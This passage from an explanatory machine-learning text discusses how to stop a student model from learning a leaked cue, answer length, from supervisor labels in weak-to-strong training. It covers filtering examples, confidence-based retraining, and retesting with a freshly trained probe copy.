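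When neither is practical, the company can drop the answers that the copy confidently identifies as long. The copy may have memorised its own training answers, so its confidence about those means little. The company can instead divide the questions into five groups and train five copies, each on four groups, and have each copy score the answers in the group it wasn't trained on. The cut-off should be well below 82%, perhaps at 70%, in case the student becomes more confident than the copy. If the copy is certain about one answer in five and half of those were long, this removes 10% of the answers. If the copy has 85% confidence in every guess, this removes half of all the answers, and the company would do better to improve its tool. The company usually doesn't know which answers are poor, so it will drop good ones too. Having experts regrade the answers instead would keep them in the training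 data.

Dropping examples has worked well in related settings. Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept only the labels their network rated most reliable. When a 1-billion-parameter model supervised a 13-billion-parameter student on general knowledge, the student achieved 96% of the possible improvement with these labels, compared with 12% with the same number of randomly chosen labels. Zhang and colleagues removed pairs of Reddit comments in which one was more than twice as long as the other, leaving 110,000 of 199,000 pairs. A model trained on the remaining pairs wrote answers averaging 57 words instead of 109, with almost no loss of accuracy in predicting preferences.

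A company can also train the student on all the labels and then retrain it on the examples about which it is most confident, as Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) do in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* This method improved results on several image datasets with misleading backgrounds, and it doesn't require anyone to record the cue. It would probably help in the first grading example, because a student with access to the lengths would be 95% confident in its marks for short answers and only 60% confident for long ones. But if the graders were wrong about 95% of the long answers, the student would be equally confident about short and long answers, and retraining would preserve the errors.

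Liu and colleagues also warn about changing the mix of examples. In their theory, the student gains less when a minority group's share of the student's data differs from its share of the supervisor's training data. If the supervisor is a model, dropping many long answers could create such a difference.

Changes to training are unlikely to make up for a severe leak. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor. On their original tasks, this term raised the share of the performance gap recovered from around 0.2 to 0.8. When they wrote the supervisor's label into the prompt, the same method recovered an average share of only 0.046.

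### Why the retest needs a fresh copy

After any of these changes, the developer should train a new copy from the student's original weights, because the old copy learned to recognise the traces in the old inputs. If it relied on a stock phrase that the tool no longer produces, its score will fall to zero even if the new summaries reveal length in some other way. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, a new classifier likewise found information that the adversary used in training had missed.

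Dropping examples creates another problem. The developer has removed the answers on which the old copy did best, so its average score on the rest will be lower whether or not they still contain traces that another copy could learn. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about filtered datasets, and say that a precise new estimate requires training a new model on the filtered data.

The developer also needs to test the new copy on questions that played no part in choosing the fix. Before training it, the developer can run the old copy on the rewritten answers as a quick check. If the old copy still beats the baseline, the input still leaks, and the developer can go back to the tool without training another copy.
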